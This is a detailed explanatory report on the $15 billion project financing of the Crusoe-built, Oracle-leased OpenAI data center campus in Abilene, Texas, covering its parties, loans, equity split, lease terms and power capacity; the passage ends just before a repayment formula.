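# The $11.6 billion financing of OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas

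## The companies, the site and the terms of the deal

On 21 May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that a data center in Abilene, Texas, had secured $11.6 billion to grow from two buildings to eight. The startup Crusoe was building it for OpenAI, and it would probably become OpenAI's largest, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's biggest data center secures $11.6 billion in funding, WSJ reports*. The new money brought the project's total funding to $15 billion, a figure that Crusoe (2025) and its two financial partners announced the same day.

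The Abilene data center is a campus of eight buildings that Oracle leases and OpenAI uses. Its computers contain Nvidia chips that train and run AI models. Phase one of the project, the first two buildings, received $3.4 billion in financing in October 2024. The $11.6 billion was for phase two, the other six buildings. The campus was the first site of Stargate, the program that OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investment company SoftBank and the Emirati fund MGX announced in January 2025 to spend up to $500 billion on AI data centers.

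### From the land to the user

Different companies own the land, the buildings and the chips. OpenAI uses the chips but owns none of the three. Its payments to Oracle start a chain of payments that reaches the landowner.

| Party | What it supplies | Whom it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Lancium | Land, substations and the connection to the grid | Its own lenders |
| The joint venture (Crusoe, Blue Owl funds, Primary Digital Infrastructure) | The buildings | Crusoe, for construction and operation; the banks that lent to the project |
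| Crusoe | Design, construction and day-to-day operation | Lancium, for the use of the land; contractors and suppliers |
| Oracle | The chips, and computing power as a service | The joint venture, in rent; Nvidia, for chips |
| OpenAI | Nothing on the site: it is the user | Oracle, for computing power |

Lancium is an energy company that prepares sites with large supplies of electricity for others to build on. It came to Abilene in 2021, and the Development Corporation of Abilene (2025), the city's economic development body, describes it as the owner and master developer of the site. By March 2025 Lancium had built a 200-megawatt substation there to step high-voltage grid power down to a level the site can use, and was building another of one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts). One gigawatt is enough for 750,000 to 1 million homes, according to the property data firm CoStar. Crusoe (2024) said when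 it announced the project that Lancium also handles the site engineering and manages the flow of power. Lancium borrows separately for its part of the work. JSA, a public relations firm for the data center industry, publicized a $600 million debt package for Lancium's sites, beginning with Abilene, and that sum is not part of the $15 billion.

The tract lies about 150 miles west of Fort Worth and covers 875 acres, making it larger than New York's Central Park, according to CoStar. Lancium uses the name Lancium Clean Campus for its whole development, which now extends beyond the eight buildings. Baxtel's *Lancium*, an entry in a data center directory, lists two more buildings for Microsoft, a separate project on land that Lancium bought in 2025.

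Crusoe holds its part of the site under a ground lease, a long lease of bare land on which the tenant puts up its own buildings. Norton Rose Fulbright (2024), the law firm that negotiated the lease for Crusoe, called it complex but published none of its terms. The ground rent is a cost of the project, whichever partner pays it.

Chase Lochmiller and Cully Cavness founded Crusoe in 2018 to use the natural gas that oil producers burn off when they have no pipeline to sell it through. The company placed generators and container-like "modular" data centers beside oil wells and ran computers that mined bitcoin, doing calculations that the bitcoin network rewards with new coins. By March 2025, it had deployed more than 425 of these data centers, with a combined capacity of just over 250 megawatts (Crusoe, 2025). That month it agreed to sell the whole mining business to NYDIG, a bitcoin finance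 company, in a deal that made Crusoe a major shareholder in the combined firm. Cavness told CNBC that AI already brought in most of Crusoe's revenue (*Crusoe Energy sells bitcoin mining unit to focus on 'huge opportunity'*).

Crusoe designs, builds and operates the Abilene data center and is also one of its owners. The company's entire mining fleet, spread across seven US states and Argentina, had about a fifth of the capacity planned for the Abilene campus, and its leaders acknowledged in May 2025 that they had never built anything close to it, according to Bisnow's *New Data Center Firm Led By Industry Vets Helps Secure $11.6B Financing*. CNBC reported Crusoe's valuation as $2.8 billion in late 2024. A funding round in September 2026 valued it at about $30.9 billion, according to TechSpot's *This startup believes smaller, modular data centers can solve AI's infrastructure bottleneck* (2026).

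Crusoe's partners supplied most of the expertise in handling very large sums. Blue Owl Capital, an alternative asset manager in New York, invests money, chiefly for institutions, insurers and private investors, in assets that do not trade on a stock exchange, such as private loans and property. It managed $273 billion at the end of March 2025. The Abilene money comes from funds that Blue Owl's property and infrastructure arm runs, so the investors in those funds bear the gains and losses. According to Bisnow, Blue Owl had become one of the most prolific backers of new data center construction by 2025, after being nearly unknown in the business two years earlier.

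Primary Digital Infrastructure was less than a year old when the phase two deal closed, but its four founders were industry veterans. Bill Stein had run Digital Realty and David Ferdman had co-founded CyrusOne, both large data center owners, while Peter Hopper and John Sheputis came from investment firms active in the field. Primary advises on data center deals and invests in them. Its share of the capital in Abilene is comparatively small, and its main contribution was bringing the parties together. "Primary essentially put the deal together," Sheputis told Bisnow. Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm for Blue Owl's funds, described Primary's role more modestly in *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025), writing that it "facilitated and advised on" phase one. Stein was also an adviser to Crusoe at the time.

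These three make up the joint venture, a partnership set up for this one project. When Crusoe announced the data center in July 2024, it expected to own the building itself, but the joint venture replaced that plan three months later. The joint venture borrows from the banks, rather than Crusoe or Blue Owl. JPMorgan Chase arranged the loan for phase one and led the lenders for phase two.

Oracle, the software and cloud computing company, is the tenant. It agreed to lease the site for 15 years, according to a Financial Times report summarized in DBTA's *Oracle Makes 40B Deal with NVIDIA for AI Data Center in Texas*. The lease covers the buildings with their power and cooling. Oracle buys the chips separately, installs them and sells OpenAI the use of them. Oracle may also pay for electricity separately from rent, since Husch Blackwell, Crusoe's local law firm, advised on the sale of energy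 to the data center's tenants.

Bisnow called OpenAI the end user, as distinct from the tenant, and in practice OpenAI is Oracle's customer. Although the project carries the Stargate name, the Stargate program had no financial involvement in the site, according to The Decoder's *Oracle drops $40 billion on Nvidia chips for OpenAI's Texas mega facility*, which drew on the Financial Times.

### How project finance works

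Bankers call this kind of arrangement project finance. The law firm Morgan Lewis defines it in *Project Finance in the Data Center Sector* (2026) as the financing of one asset, or a fixed group of assets, in which the lenders rely mainly on the revenue from those assets for repayment.

Suppose a data center will cost $100 million. The developer sets up a new company that will own only this building. The company signs a 15-year lease with a large tenant, which promises to pay $10 million a year, after running costs, from the day it moves in. Because of that promise, a bank agrees to lend $70 million. The owners put in the other $30 million, called the equity. These proportions are realistic. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that debt often covers 70 to 80 percent of the cost of data center buildings and their power supply.

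The bank pays out the $70 million in installments as the building goes up and the equipment arrives. This is called a construction loan. Such loans usually run for three to five years, long enough to cover construction and the first stretch of operation, according to Messina, Moniri and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperscaler Data Centers*, a guide from the law firm Skadden. By then the riskiest period is over because the building exists and the rent is coming in, so a more cautious investor, such as an insurance company, will lend against it for longer and at a lower rate. The project company borrows $70 million from the insurer and pays off the bank, and people in the industry say the new loan "takes out" the old one.

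If the insurer charges 6 percent interest and the project company repays the loan in equal payments over the 15-year lease, the company pays about $7.2 million a year. That leaves $2.8 million of the rent for the owners, a yearly return of a little over 9 percent on their $30 million. When the lease ends, they own the building free of debt.

Suppose the tenant goes bankrupt in the first year and the building has to be sold. If it sells for $80 million, the lender takes its $70 million first and the owners get $10 million. If it sells for $60 million, the owners get nothing and the lender is $10 million short. The lender cannot make up the difference from the owners' other property, because the borrower was the project company, which owned only the building. Lawyers call such a loan non-recourse. Morgan Lewis notes that many real loans are a compromise in which the owners promise additional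 support until the building is complete and has passed its tests. After that, the lender relies on the project alone.

A developer can also arrange its exit before construction begins through a forward takeout, in which an investor commits to buy or fund the building once it is complete. If a pension fund had promised to pay $110 million for the invented building on completion, the construction bank would have known from the start how it would be repaid, and the developer would have fixed its profit at $10 million, provided it finished on budget. Crusoe (2024) described phase one as a "fully funded forward takeout" with Blue Owl's funds and Primary as joint sponsors.

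All of this depends on the rent, so lenders study the tenant as closely as the building. Messina and colleagues write that lenders examine factors including the tenant's credit, its rights to end the lease early, the developer's track record and whether the construction contract caps the price. ArentFox Schiff's *An Introduction to US Data Center Financing Structures for AI Infrastructure Development* adds access to power and the difficulty of getting permits.

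Lenders' preferred tenants are hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centers. Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, names Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Oracle, and notes that all five have investment-grade credit ratings, which means the rating agencies consider them unlikely to default. OpenAI has no public rating, and he thinks it could not support a financing of this size by itself. It therefore gets its computing power through a hyperscaler, whose credit supports the financing. In Abilene, that hyperscaler is Oracle.

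### Measuring a data center by its power

The industry describes the size of a data center by the electricity it can draw rather than by its floor area, and there are two ways to count. IT power is the electricity available to the computers themselves. Total facility power also includes cooling, lighting and the losses in the electrical equipment. The research group Epoch AI sets out the relation in Epoch AI's *Methodology*:

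total facility power = IT power × peak power usage effectiveness

The last term is the ratio of the two at full capacity. It is always above one and tends to be higher where hot summers require more cooling.

Epoch AI compared estimates from six sources, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147 megawatts of total facility power for each Abilene building, or just under 1.2 gigawatts for the eight-building campus. Its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts IT power at 103 megawatts per building, or 824 megawatts for all eight. Total facility power is therefore about 1.4 times IT power.

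The companies' announcements mix IT power and total facility power without labeling them. The 206 megawatts that Crusoe gave for phase one matches the IT power of two buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) shows that the 1.2 gigawatts in the May 2025 announcement is the total facility power of eight. Phase two took the campus from two buildings to eight, and its capacity grew fourfold on either measure. Comparing the two announced figures directly would wrongly suggest that the project became nearly six times as large.

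## The first two buildings and the change of customer, 2024 to March 2025

### Lancium's site

Lancium first planned its Abilene site for bitcoin mining. In December 2021 it announced a campus of about 800 acres for miners and other heavy users of electricity, as CryptoNewz (2021) reported. The campus would start at 200 megawatts, with room to grow past one gigawatt, and provide 57 full-time jobs. Michael McNamara, Lancium's chief executive, said the company had picked Abilene for its nearby wind and solar power, its workforce and its room for growth. Wind farms in West Texas sometimes generate more electricity than the transmission lines can carry to the big cities, so a large user nearby can buy the surplus cheaply.

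Lancium broke ground in late 2022, according to *JP Morgan Chase Supplies $2.3B for Texas Data Center Project* (Coen, 2025). OpenAI released ChatGPT at about the same time. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI boom that followed led the developers to change their plans and enlarge their designs.

The site already had a grid connection from the mining plan. Epoch AI dates the 200-megawatt substation to 2022 and its expansion to 2024. *Inside the First Stargate AI Data Center* (Ghaffary, Ford and Chang, 2025) notes that such upgrades can take years. A developer who arrived in 2024 could therefore start well ahead of one with bare land.

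It is less clear how much of phase one the substation could power. Epoch AI judges it sufficient for both buildings, but also estimates total facility power at 147 megawatts per building, or 294 for the two, so the enlargement would probably have had to add a lot of capacity. ENR, a construction magazine, reported that the substation could not adequately supply the project, especially once the project expanded, and that the team added a gas power plant to make up the difference.

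When Crusoe announced the joint venture in October 2024, it wrote that the availability of low-carbon power had "factored heavily into site selection." Its provisional power plan relied on renewable sources, including the surrounding wind farms and perhaps a large solar installation on the site, and did not mention gas. In 2025 Crusoe still gave wind as a main reason for choosing the site, emphasizing its abundance and low cost, according to Fierce Network's *Crusoe starts phase 2 of 1.2 GW AI data center build*. But a large substation already standing was much rarer in West Texas than wind, and probably mattered at least as much to customers in a hurry. Ghaffary and colleagues add that the light regulation of the Texas grid also attracted the developers, because it gave them more freedom in how they got their power.

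### From xAI to OpenAI

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, considered Abilene before OpenAI did. The news site The Information reported in January 2025 that Musk had talked to Oracle and Crusoe about designing a site there, code-named Project Ludicrous after a joke in the film *Spaceballs*. The report, quoted in Siegler's *From 'Space Balls' to 'Stargate'*, cites three people who worked on the deal. A person familiar with the discussions also told Ghaffary and colleagues at Bloomberg Businessweek that Oracle was talking with Musk about the site before Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, got involved. The two accounts agree, but all the sources were anonymous and the newsrooms may have shared one.

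In July 2024 The Information reported that xAI and Oracle had ended talks on a $10 billion server deal, partly because Musk was demanding a supercomputer sooner than Oracle thought possible. Oracle also worried that xAI's preferred location had too little power. Bajwa and Singh (2024), in *Musk's xAI, Oracle end talks on $10 billion server deal*, summarized that report for Reuters and added that, according to their own source, Oracle had already contracted the capacity to another customer. Their article does not mention Abilene, so the location short of power may have been elsewhere. Musk built his data center in Memphis instead, in 122 days according to Siegler, who notes some dispute about how complete it was when xAI announced it that September.

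The other customer was almost certainly OpenAI. On 11 June 2024, a month before the news about xAI, Oracle (2024) announced that OpenAI would use its cloud for additional computing capacity. The Information also reported that Oracle's work with Crusoe on a site for OpenAI began in June. Crusoe says construction started that month, and Epoch AI's satellite images show land being cleared for the first two buildings from 31 May. Clearing may therefore have begun while the customer was still changing. Work on the second building began in September, according to construction filings collected by Lockwood.

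OpenAI could not rent directly from Oracle because Microsoft, its largest backer, was by contract its exclusive cloud provider. The companies therefore put Microsoft between them. Under the plan Data Center Dynamics described in July 2024, citing The Information, Crusoe would run the data center, and Oracle would lease it and install 100,000 GPUs. Oracle would rent the servers to Microsoft, which would provide them to OpenAI. Publicly, Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI presented this as an extension of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, onto Oracle's machines. Data Center Dynamics reported in October that Microsoft had little other involvement in the project, and that its role let it keep calling itself OpenAI's exclusive provider.

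OpenAI also played down the shift at first. After the June announcement, it clarified that it was still training its most advanced models in Microsoft's cloud, according to The Decoder.

### Why OpenAI looked beyond Microsoft

OpenAI's main complaint about Microsoft was speed. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told shareholders in 2024 that Microsoft was not supplying computing power fast enough. In October, after OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion, she told employees that the company would do more to find its own data centers and chips. Altman feared that Microsoft would deliver servers too slowly for OpenAI to stay ahead of xAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly turns to Oracle*. OpenAI therefore wanted Oracle's capacity, although xAI had earlier found Oracle too slow.

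The hurry came from a belief that AI models improve predictably as their developers use more data and computing power. Peter Hoeschele, who runs infrastructure strategy at OpenAI, traced Stargate to a paper that OpenAI researchers published at the start of the decade, which described these relationships, known as scaling laws. If they held, a company that could not get enough chips would fall behind however good its researchers were.

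Microsoft had reasons to hold back. It would have had to spend on data centers years before it knew whether OpenAI's demand would last. OpenAI wanted more computing power to train new systems, while Microsoft "may not have been moving that same direction," Craig Ellis, an analyst at B. Riley Securities, told Fortune (2025). Siegler argues that Microsoft also saw less point in paying for the most expensive training runs when rivals could copy much of the benefit at a fraction of the cost. These are outsiders' readings of Microsoft's motives. The complaint about speed is better supported, although it comes from OpenAI's side and became public through leaks.

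By October 2024, before Crusoe and its partners had announced the funding for two buildings, OpenAI was in talks to rent the entire Abilene data center. Data Center Dynamics reported that the site would have just under one gigawatt by mid-2026, and possibly two gigawatts if Oracle could find the power.

### The $3.4 billion joint venture

Crusoe announced the first 200 megawatts on 18 July 2024, along with a plan to expand to 1.2 gigawatts. It said a "multibillion-dollar investment" supported the project but did not name the investor (Crusoe, 2024). The investor became public on 15 October, when Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure announced the $3.4 billion joint venture.

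The money was for two buildings totaling 206 megawatts and 998,000 square feet. Together they would hold up to 100,000 GPUs on one network, so all the chips could work on a single model. In July Crusoe had claimed 100,000 for each building. The October figure of 100,000 for both is more believable, since Crusoe later gave a maximum of 50,000 Nvidia GB200 chips per building.

The project was "build-to-suit," meaning Crusoe was designing it for a tenant that had already committed to it. The announcement described the tenant only as a "Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant" that had a long-term lease on all of the space and was due to start moving in during the first half of 2025. In January 2025 Bloomberg reported that the tenant was Oracle, citing people familiar with the matter. Crusoe was still declining to comment on its customers that May.

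Crusoe called the deal a "fully funded forward takeout." In an ordinary forward takeout, the developer and its bank bear the risk that the building won't be finished. In the announcement, Bill Stein of Primary described this kind of business as his firm's strategy, which was to buy "stabilized assets," buildings that are complete, occupied and earning rent, so that developers could get their money back and put it into the next project.

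In Abilene, Blue Owl's funds and Primary went further by becoming joint sponsors of a data center that was still under construction, and the joint venture they belonged to later took out the construction loan. Unless Crusoe had agreed to cover the losses, this exposed them to delays and cost overruns that an investor who pays only on completion can avoid.

"Fully funded" has no fixed legal meaning, and Crusoe did not define it. It probably means that the partners had lined up the entire $3.4 billion when they signed, so that Crusoe would not have to look for more money halfway through. News of the bank loan came only three months later, so either JPMorgan had already committed in October or Blue Owl's funds were ready to cover the full amount until a bank replaced part of it. Either way, Crusoe, which investors valued at $2.8 billion late that year, could go ahead with a project that cost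 more than the company was worth.

### JPMorgan's $2.3 billion loan

The loan became public in January 2025, the same week as Stargate. JPMorgan Chase lent the joint venture $2.3 billion to build phase one, and the property brokerage Newmark arranged the transaction. Kirkland & Ellis, Blue Owl's lawyers, say JPMorgan "arranged" the loan, so other banks may have taken a share of it.

The loan was probably part of the $3.4 billion, judging by the lawyers' description. If so, the owners put in the other $1.1 billion, and debt covered about 68 percent of the total, a little below the usual range for data centers.

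Coen compares the Abilene loan with another that Newmark worked on, in which banks led by Société Générale provided $600 million for a 50-megawatt data center in Chester, Virginia. Blue Owl was a partner there too. The Abilene loan was nearly four times as large, for about four times the capacity, which works out at $11.2 million per megawatt, against $12 million in Chester. The two projects may not count their megawatts in the same way, so the small difference means little. Still, JPMorgan does not seem to have lent more per megawatt than other banks were lending for a much smaller building, although the amount of money that depended on one site and one tenant was new.

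Unlike an ordinary forward takeout, this one probably did not settle how the bank would be repaid, because the investors already owned part of the borrower. Repayment would more likely come from a new, longer-term loan once Oracle was paying rent, or from a sale of the buildings, both of which depend on the lease with Oracle.

### Stargate and the end of Microsoft's exclusivity

On 21 January 2025 Altman announced Stargate at the White House with President Trump, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank. OpenAI had already used the name for a $100 billion supercomputer that it and Microsoft had discussed building by about 2030, according to the report that Siegler quotes. Microsoft's employees called the supercomputer Mercury.

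The new Stargate was to be a separate company, with OpenAI responsible for operations and SoftBank for raising money. A person familiar with the agreement told Ghaffary and colleagues that OpenAI and SoftBank would each put in $19 billion to start, and Oracle and MGX $7 billion each. That makes $52 billion, about a tenth of the $500 billion the partners said they would spend. Stargate was a private program with the president's public support, although Kirkland & Ellis calls it a federal government initiative.

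The Abilene project predated the Stargate announcement. By the day of the announcement, it had a tenant and $3.4 billion in funding, and construction had been under way for seven months. When Abram Brown of The Information visited in February, two H-shaped buildings were partly complete. "This was all trees and shrubs back in June last year," Chase Lochmiller, Crusoe's chief executive, told him. Siegler dismissed the Stargate announcement as largely a bundle of old ones. OpenAI executives later said something similar, telling Seetharaman and Wang of Reuters that Stargate now included data center projects launched months before the program itself. Abilene became the first Stargate site because it was the furthest along.

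A second announcement on the same day mattered more for the site. Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement to let OpenAI build its own computing capacity, mainly for research and training models, Fortune reported. Oracle no longer needed Microsoft as a go-between, because OpenAI could now use other cloud companies as long as Microsoft had a right of first refusal, meaning the first chance to supply the capacity itself.

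No company has said exactly when the customer changed in Abilene. In March 2025 Data Center Dynamics wrote only that the contract was "believed to have transferred" to Stargate. By May, Ghaffary and colleagues were describing a simpler arrangement without Microsoft, in which Oracle would lease the data center and fill it with servers, and OpenAI would be the main customer. Microsoft returned in 2026 as the tenant of the two buildings next door.

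The change made little difference on paper to the joint venture and its bank, because Oracle remained the tenant after January 2025 and its rent still secured the loan. But Oracle had planned to rent its servers to Microsoft, one of the most creditworthy companies in the world. It would now rent them to OpenAI, which had no public credit rating and depended on investors for much of its money. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe the rent. How much protection Oracle lost is hard to judge without the contracts, since Microsoft might have limited its liability for servers that it was only passing along to OpenAI.

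### Phase two breaks ground

On 18 March 2025 Crusoe announced that it had begun building the other six buildings. They would bring the campus to about 4 million square feet and were due to be finished in mid-2026, according to insideHPC's *Crusoe Expands AI Data Center Campus in Abilene to 1.2 GW* (2025). Crusoe had planned the expansion since the previous July, and in January a person familiar with the phase one loan had told Coen that the owners were considering it. Crusoe would not tell Data Center Dynamics whether the new buildings were for Stargate.

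Crusoe and its partners did not announce the $11.6 billion for phase two until 21 May. By then the work was well beyond clearing land, and someone was already paying for it. Ghaffary and colleagues described thousands of people working day and night on the six buildings.

JPMorgan's first loan probably didn't cover the early costs of phase two, because it was for the first two buildings and project lenders normally restrict their money to the assets they are lending against. The owners may have used their own cash, Oracle may have paid something in advance, or a short-term loan may have covered the costs until the main financing could repay it. Crusoe seems most likely to have paid them, because it had also started phase one four months before the joint venture was announced. But Crusoe was already talking about a multibillion-dollar investment in July 2024, so outside money may have been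 involved even then.

The gap may also have been shorter than it looks. Husch Blackwell, Crusoe's local law firm, writes that it helped the company reach "financial close" on phase two, the point at which the parties have signed the financing contracts and met the lenders' conditions for paying out money. Companies often wait before announcing this, so the partners could have had access to the $11.6 billion days or weeks before 21 May. Unless they already had it in March, whoever paid for the first weeks of work risked the rest of the money not arriving.

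## The $11.6 billion financing of May 2025

### The Journal's report and the companies' announcement

Two accounts of the phase two financing came out on 21 May 2025, and they share little beyond the $15 billion total and the growth from two buildings to eight. The $11.6 billion figure comes from Berber Jin's Wall Street Journal article, *OpenAI's Biggest Data Center Secures $11.6 Billion in Funding* (2025). Jin described the money as new "funding commitments," a mix of debt and equity, and wrote that Crusoe and Blue Owl were both contributing cash. He named Oracle as the tenant and OpenAI as Oracle's customer.

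The companies disclosed less. In the announcement Crusoe published, the three partners did not name Oracle or OpenAI, mention a loan, or give a separate figure for phase two. They came closest to identifying the tenant when quoting Marc Zahr, Blue Owl's co-president, who said his firm wanted to be "a key capital provider for the world's leading hyperscalers."

The $15 billion in their headline, which refers to the "second phase of $15 billion joint venture," covers all eight buildings. Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Lends $7B on Oracle-Leased Texas Data Center Development* (2025) mistakenly reported it as the amount for phase two alone. Subtracting the $3.4 billion that the same partners announced in October 2024 leaves exactly $11.6 billion, which matches the Journal's figure, though the companies did not publish that figure themselves. Reuters repeated the Journal's figures but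 did not confirm them, since OpenAI and Crusoe did not immediately respond to its questions, as Bajwa noted.

The Information reported that JPMorgan had agreed to lend more than $7 billion, citing two people with direct knowledge of the deal, and that the loan left the project "fully funded." Commercial Observer reported that a group of lenders led by JPMorgan provided $7.1 billion and that the parties finalized the loan on the day of the announcement. Newmark, the brokerage that had arranged the phase one loan, also arranged this one.

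### The division into debt and equity

The reports of the two loans and the two funding totals are enough to rebuild the financing.

| | Loan | Other funding | Total | Loan as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase one, two buildings | $2.3 billion | $1.1 billion | $3.4 billion | 68% |
| Phase two, six buildings | $7.1 billion | $4.5 billion | $11.6 billion | 61% |
| Whole campus | $9.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $15.0 billion | 63% |

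The "other funding" column shows each total minus its loan. Most of it is probably equity, but some could be other debt, for example if Blue Owl's funds borrowed part of what they contributed.

The banks lent about the same amount per building in both phases, $1.15 billion in phase one and $1.18 billion in phase two. Other funding rose from $550 million to $750 million per building, so the owners covered most of the increase in cost. The phase two loan was about $11.5 million per megawatt of IT power. Commercial Observer mentions another JPMorgan loan from 2025, $2 billion for a 175-megawatt campus near Salt Lake City, or about $11.4 million per megawatt. Developers count megawatts differently, but JPMorgan seems to have used a similar standard to size both loans.

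Debt of 63 percent is a little below the 70 to 80 percent that Van Nieuwerburgh considers usual for data center buildings and their power supply, and near the bottom of the 60 to 80 percent range that Lev, a property finance company, gives for data center construction loans. The owners' equity therefore gave lenders somewhat more protection against losses than is common, perhaps because of the project's size or the developer's inexperience.

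Some accounts divide the money into $9.6 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity. Those figures come from a Financial Times article published the same week, which Siegler quotes in *The Stargate Data Center Layer Cake*. People close to the matter told the newspaper that JPMorgan had provided most of the debt through two loans totaling $9.6 billion, including the new $7.1 billion. That would make the phase one loan $2.5 billion instead of $2.3 billion. No public source explains the $200 million difference. The owners may have enlarged the first loan after January, or the newspaper's sources may have counted something that others left out. The $2.3 billion figure has better support because Kirkland & Ellis published it.

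The $5 billion is probably rounded. The Financial Times wrote that Crusoe and Blue Owl had invested "about" $5 billion in cash, and subtracting $9.6 billion from $15 billion leaves $5.4 billion. Sacra's *Crusoe*, a company profile, omits the "about," and its two parts add up to only $14.6 billion. The profile then mentions the $7.1 billion loan "separately," although the $9.6 billion already includes it, so a reader could easily count it twice. Bisnow gives $4 billion for phase one, which would bring the whole project to $15.6 billion, more than the announced total. These discrepancies make little difference to debt's share of the total, which would be 64 percent instead of 63 with $9.6 billion of loans.

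### The lenders behind JPMorgan

JPMorgan led the $7.1 billion loan and other banks took part, though headlines gave the impression that JPMorgan had lent the entire amount. According to TBPN Digest's *Crusoe Energy secures $15B financing for 1.2 GW Abilene data center campus* (2025), Bank of America was one of the other lenders. That page summarizes an interview with Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, but gets his surname wrong, so its other details may also be wrong.

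In a syndicated loan, a lead bank negotiates the terms and recruits other banks to lend part of the money, which limits how much any of them can lose on one building or one tenant. S&P Global (2026) describes a loan almost the same size as Abilene's, the $6.92 billion that 11 lenders provided to the data center company QTS in December 2025. If 11 banks had split the Abilene loan equally, each would have lent about $650 million. The actual number of lenders and their shares are not public.

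Gete and Mercader (2026), two economists who counted more than $110 billion of new data center mortgages in four years, report that the large institutions that make most data center loans regularly pass on the risk by syndicating the loans, selling them, or packaging them into bonds. Commercial Observer called the Abilene loan a "balance sheet deal," which normally means that the lenders plan to keep the loan on their books instead of turning it into bonds. They could still sell parts of it to one another later. JPMorgan's exposure to the campus may therefore be well below the $9.4 billion or $9.6 billion that news reports attribute to it.

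### How the money arrives

In headlines, "secured" funding means only that the money has been promised. The Abilene loan is also secured in the banking sense, meaning it is backed by property that the lender can take if the borrower doesn't pay.

Jin's phrase "funding commitments" is more exact, because a commitment is a contractual promise to provide money later if the borrower meets certain conditions. As with any construction loan, the joint venture would have drawn the money in installments rather than receiving all $11.6 billion on 21 May, with an engineer or other adviser normally checking progress for the banks. Lenders often require the owners to spend their own share first, so that the banks' money goes into a project that is already partly built. Whether the Abilene lenders required this is not public.

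Drawing the money gradually saves interest. Suppose the joint venture borrowed the $7.1 billion in equal monthly amounts over the 13 months to the planned completion in mid-2026, at an assumed interest rate of 6.5 percent. It would owe about half the loan on average and pay roughly $250 million in interest. If it borrowed everything on the first day, it would pay about $500 million. Banks usually also charge a fee, lower than the interest, on money they have promised but not yet lent, because they have to keep it available.

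Likewise, The Information's "fully funded" means that the partners had been promised enough money to finish all eight buildings at the expected cost. They would need more if the cost rose, and the banks could withhold the next installment if the partners failed to meet the loan's conditions.

### Oracle's lease as security

Crusoe could not have borrowed this much on its own credit, since the two loans came to more than three times its valuation in late 2024. OpenAI was losing money, so the banks were relying on Oracle's promise to pay rent for many years.

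By the time phase two closed, that promise covered the entire campus. *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development*, from Blue Owl's lawyers at Kirkland & Ellis, describes all eight buildings as fully leased for the long term to one "Fortune 100 hyperscaler tenant," so the banks did not have to guess whether Crusoe could fill the space. Lochmiller said in his interview that long contracts with highly creditworthy customers make capital available on this scale. He scorned newcomers who have some land and a nearby power line and hope to attract a hyperscaler later. That view favors Crusoe, which already had such a customer, but lenders generally do treat data centers the way he describes.

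The borrower is also separate from Crusoe's other business. TBPN Digest describes a dedicated property company that owns the buildings. A Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation record lists the owner of one 484,960-square-foot building as Abilene DC 1, LLC, with an address in Denver, where Crusoe is based. The owners of a limited liability company (LLC) can normally lose only what they have put into it. If Crusoe's cloud business failed, its creditors would have no direct claim on the rent from Abilene, though they might be able to take Crusoe's share in the joint venture.

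A lease gives lenders less assurance before the tenant moves in and starts paying rent, so until then the banks also depended on Crusoe's ability to build. John Sheputis of Primary Digital Infrastructure told Bisnow that his firm's experienced founders helped persuade Oracle, OpenAI and JPMorgan that the project could keep to its schedule. He said Primary also checked the project for Blue Owl and helped design a deal whose risks Blue Owl could accept. Sheputis was promoting his own company, but his explanation is plausible because Crusoe had built little before. The banks could also see the progress at the site, where the first two buildings were nearly ready for power less than a year after construction began. JPMorgan already had a loan on those buildings, so it probably knew better than any outsider whether Crusoe was keeping to its budget.

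### Fifteen years or seventeen

The 15-year term in the May 2025 reports is the length of Oracle's lease of the buildings. Jin, The Information and the Financial Times all link it to Oracle. Jin describes OpenAI's agreement to rent servers from Oracle as separate and doesn't give its length. TBPN Digest mentions a 15-year "offtake agreement," a contract to buy what a project produces. It describes the customer as investment-grade, which fits Oracle and not OpenAI, although the term "offtake" could also suggest OpenAI's purchase of computing power.

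A later Financial Times article, republished by The Irish Times as *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025), gives the lease as 17 years. The two numbers may describe the same contract. The whole campus was to take about two years to build, so a lease that runs for 15 years after completion would end about 17 years after work began. Or each building may have its own lease, as TBPN Digest suggests, with different start dates but the same end date. Oracle and the joint venture may also have extended the lease after May. More sources report 15 years, so it is the safer figure for calculating repayments.

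OpenAI's contract could well be shorter than 15 years. According to the same Financial Times article, OpenAI signed computing deals in 2025 worth $1.4 trillion over about eight years. That total has no separate figure for Abilene, which OpenAI had agreed to use in 2024, but the eight-year span suggests that OpenAI does not normally commit for 15 years. If its contract with Oracle ends before Oracle's lease does, Oracle will have to find another user or pay rent for buildings it no longer needs.

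A 15-year lease is ordinary for this kind of tenant. Realty Income, a company that owns leased commercial property, describes leases of 15 to 20 years on a group of data centers in Northern Virginia, with rent that rises every year. The leases are "triple-net," meaning the tenant pays the property taxes, insurance and maintenance in addition to the rent. Blue Owl favors this arrangement and explains in its *2025 Market Outlook* (2025) that its tenants take on the risk of higher expenses. Sacra lists 15-year triple-net leases among Crusoe's sources of revenue, so Oracle's lease is probably of this kind. If so, Oracle would pay for any increase in insurance premiums or repair bills, and the rent available for the loan payments would be more certain.

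Meta made a very different deal with Blue Owl's funds later in 2025, for a data center called Hyperion. Its leases had an initial term of only four years, with options to extend. To make up for the shorter commitment, Meta promised the owners a capped payment if it left during the first 16 years of operation and the campus had lost too much value. Oracle appears to have given its landlords in Abilene simpler protection by agreeing to stay for the whole period. That depends on its rights to end the lease early, which nobody has published.

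### An assumed example of the repayments

Neither the rent nor the interest rate is public, so the following figures are assumptions that show how the deal could work.

Suppose Oracle pays a yearly rent equal to 8 percent of what the campus cost. On $15 billion, that is $1.2 billion a year. Suppose also that the joint venture owes $9.4 billion when the campus opens and repays it in equal yearly payments over 15 years, at 6.5 percent interest. The formula for the yearly payment is:

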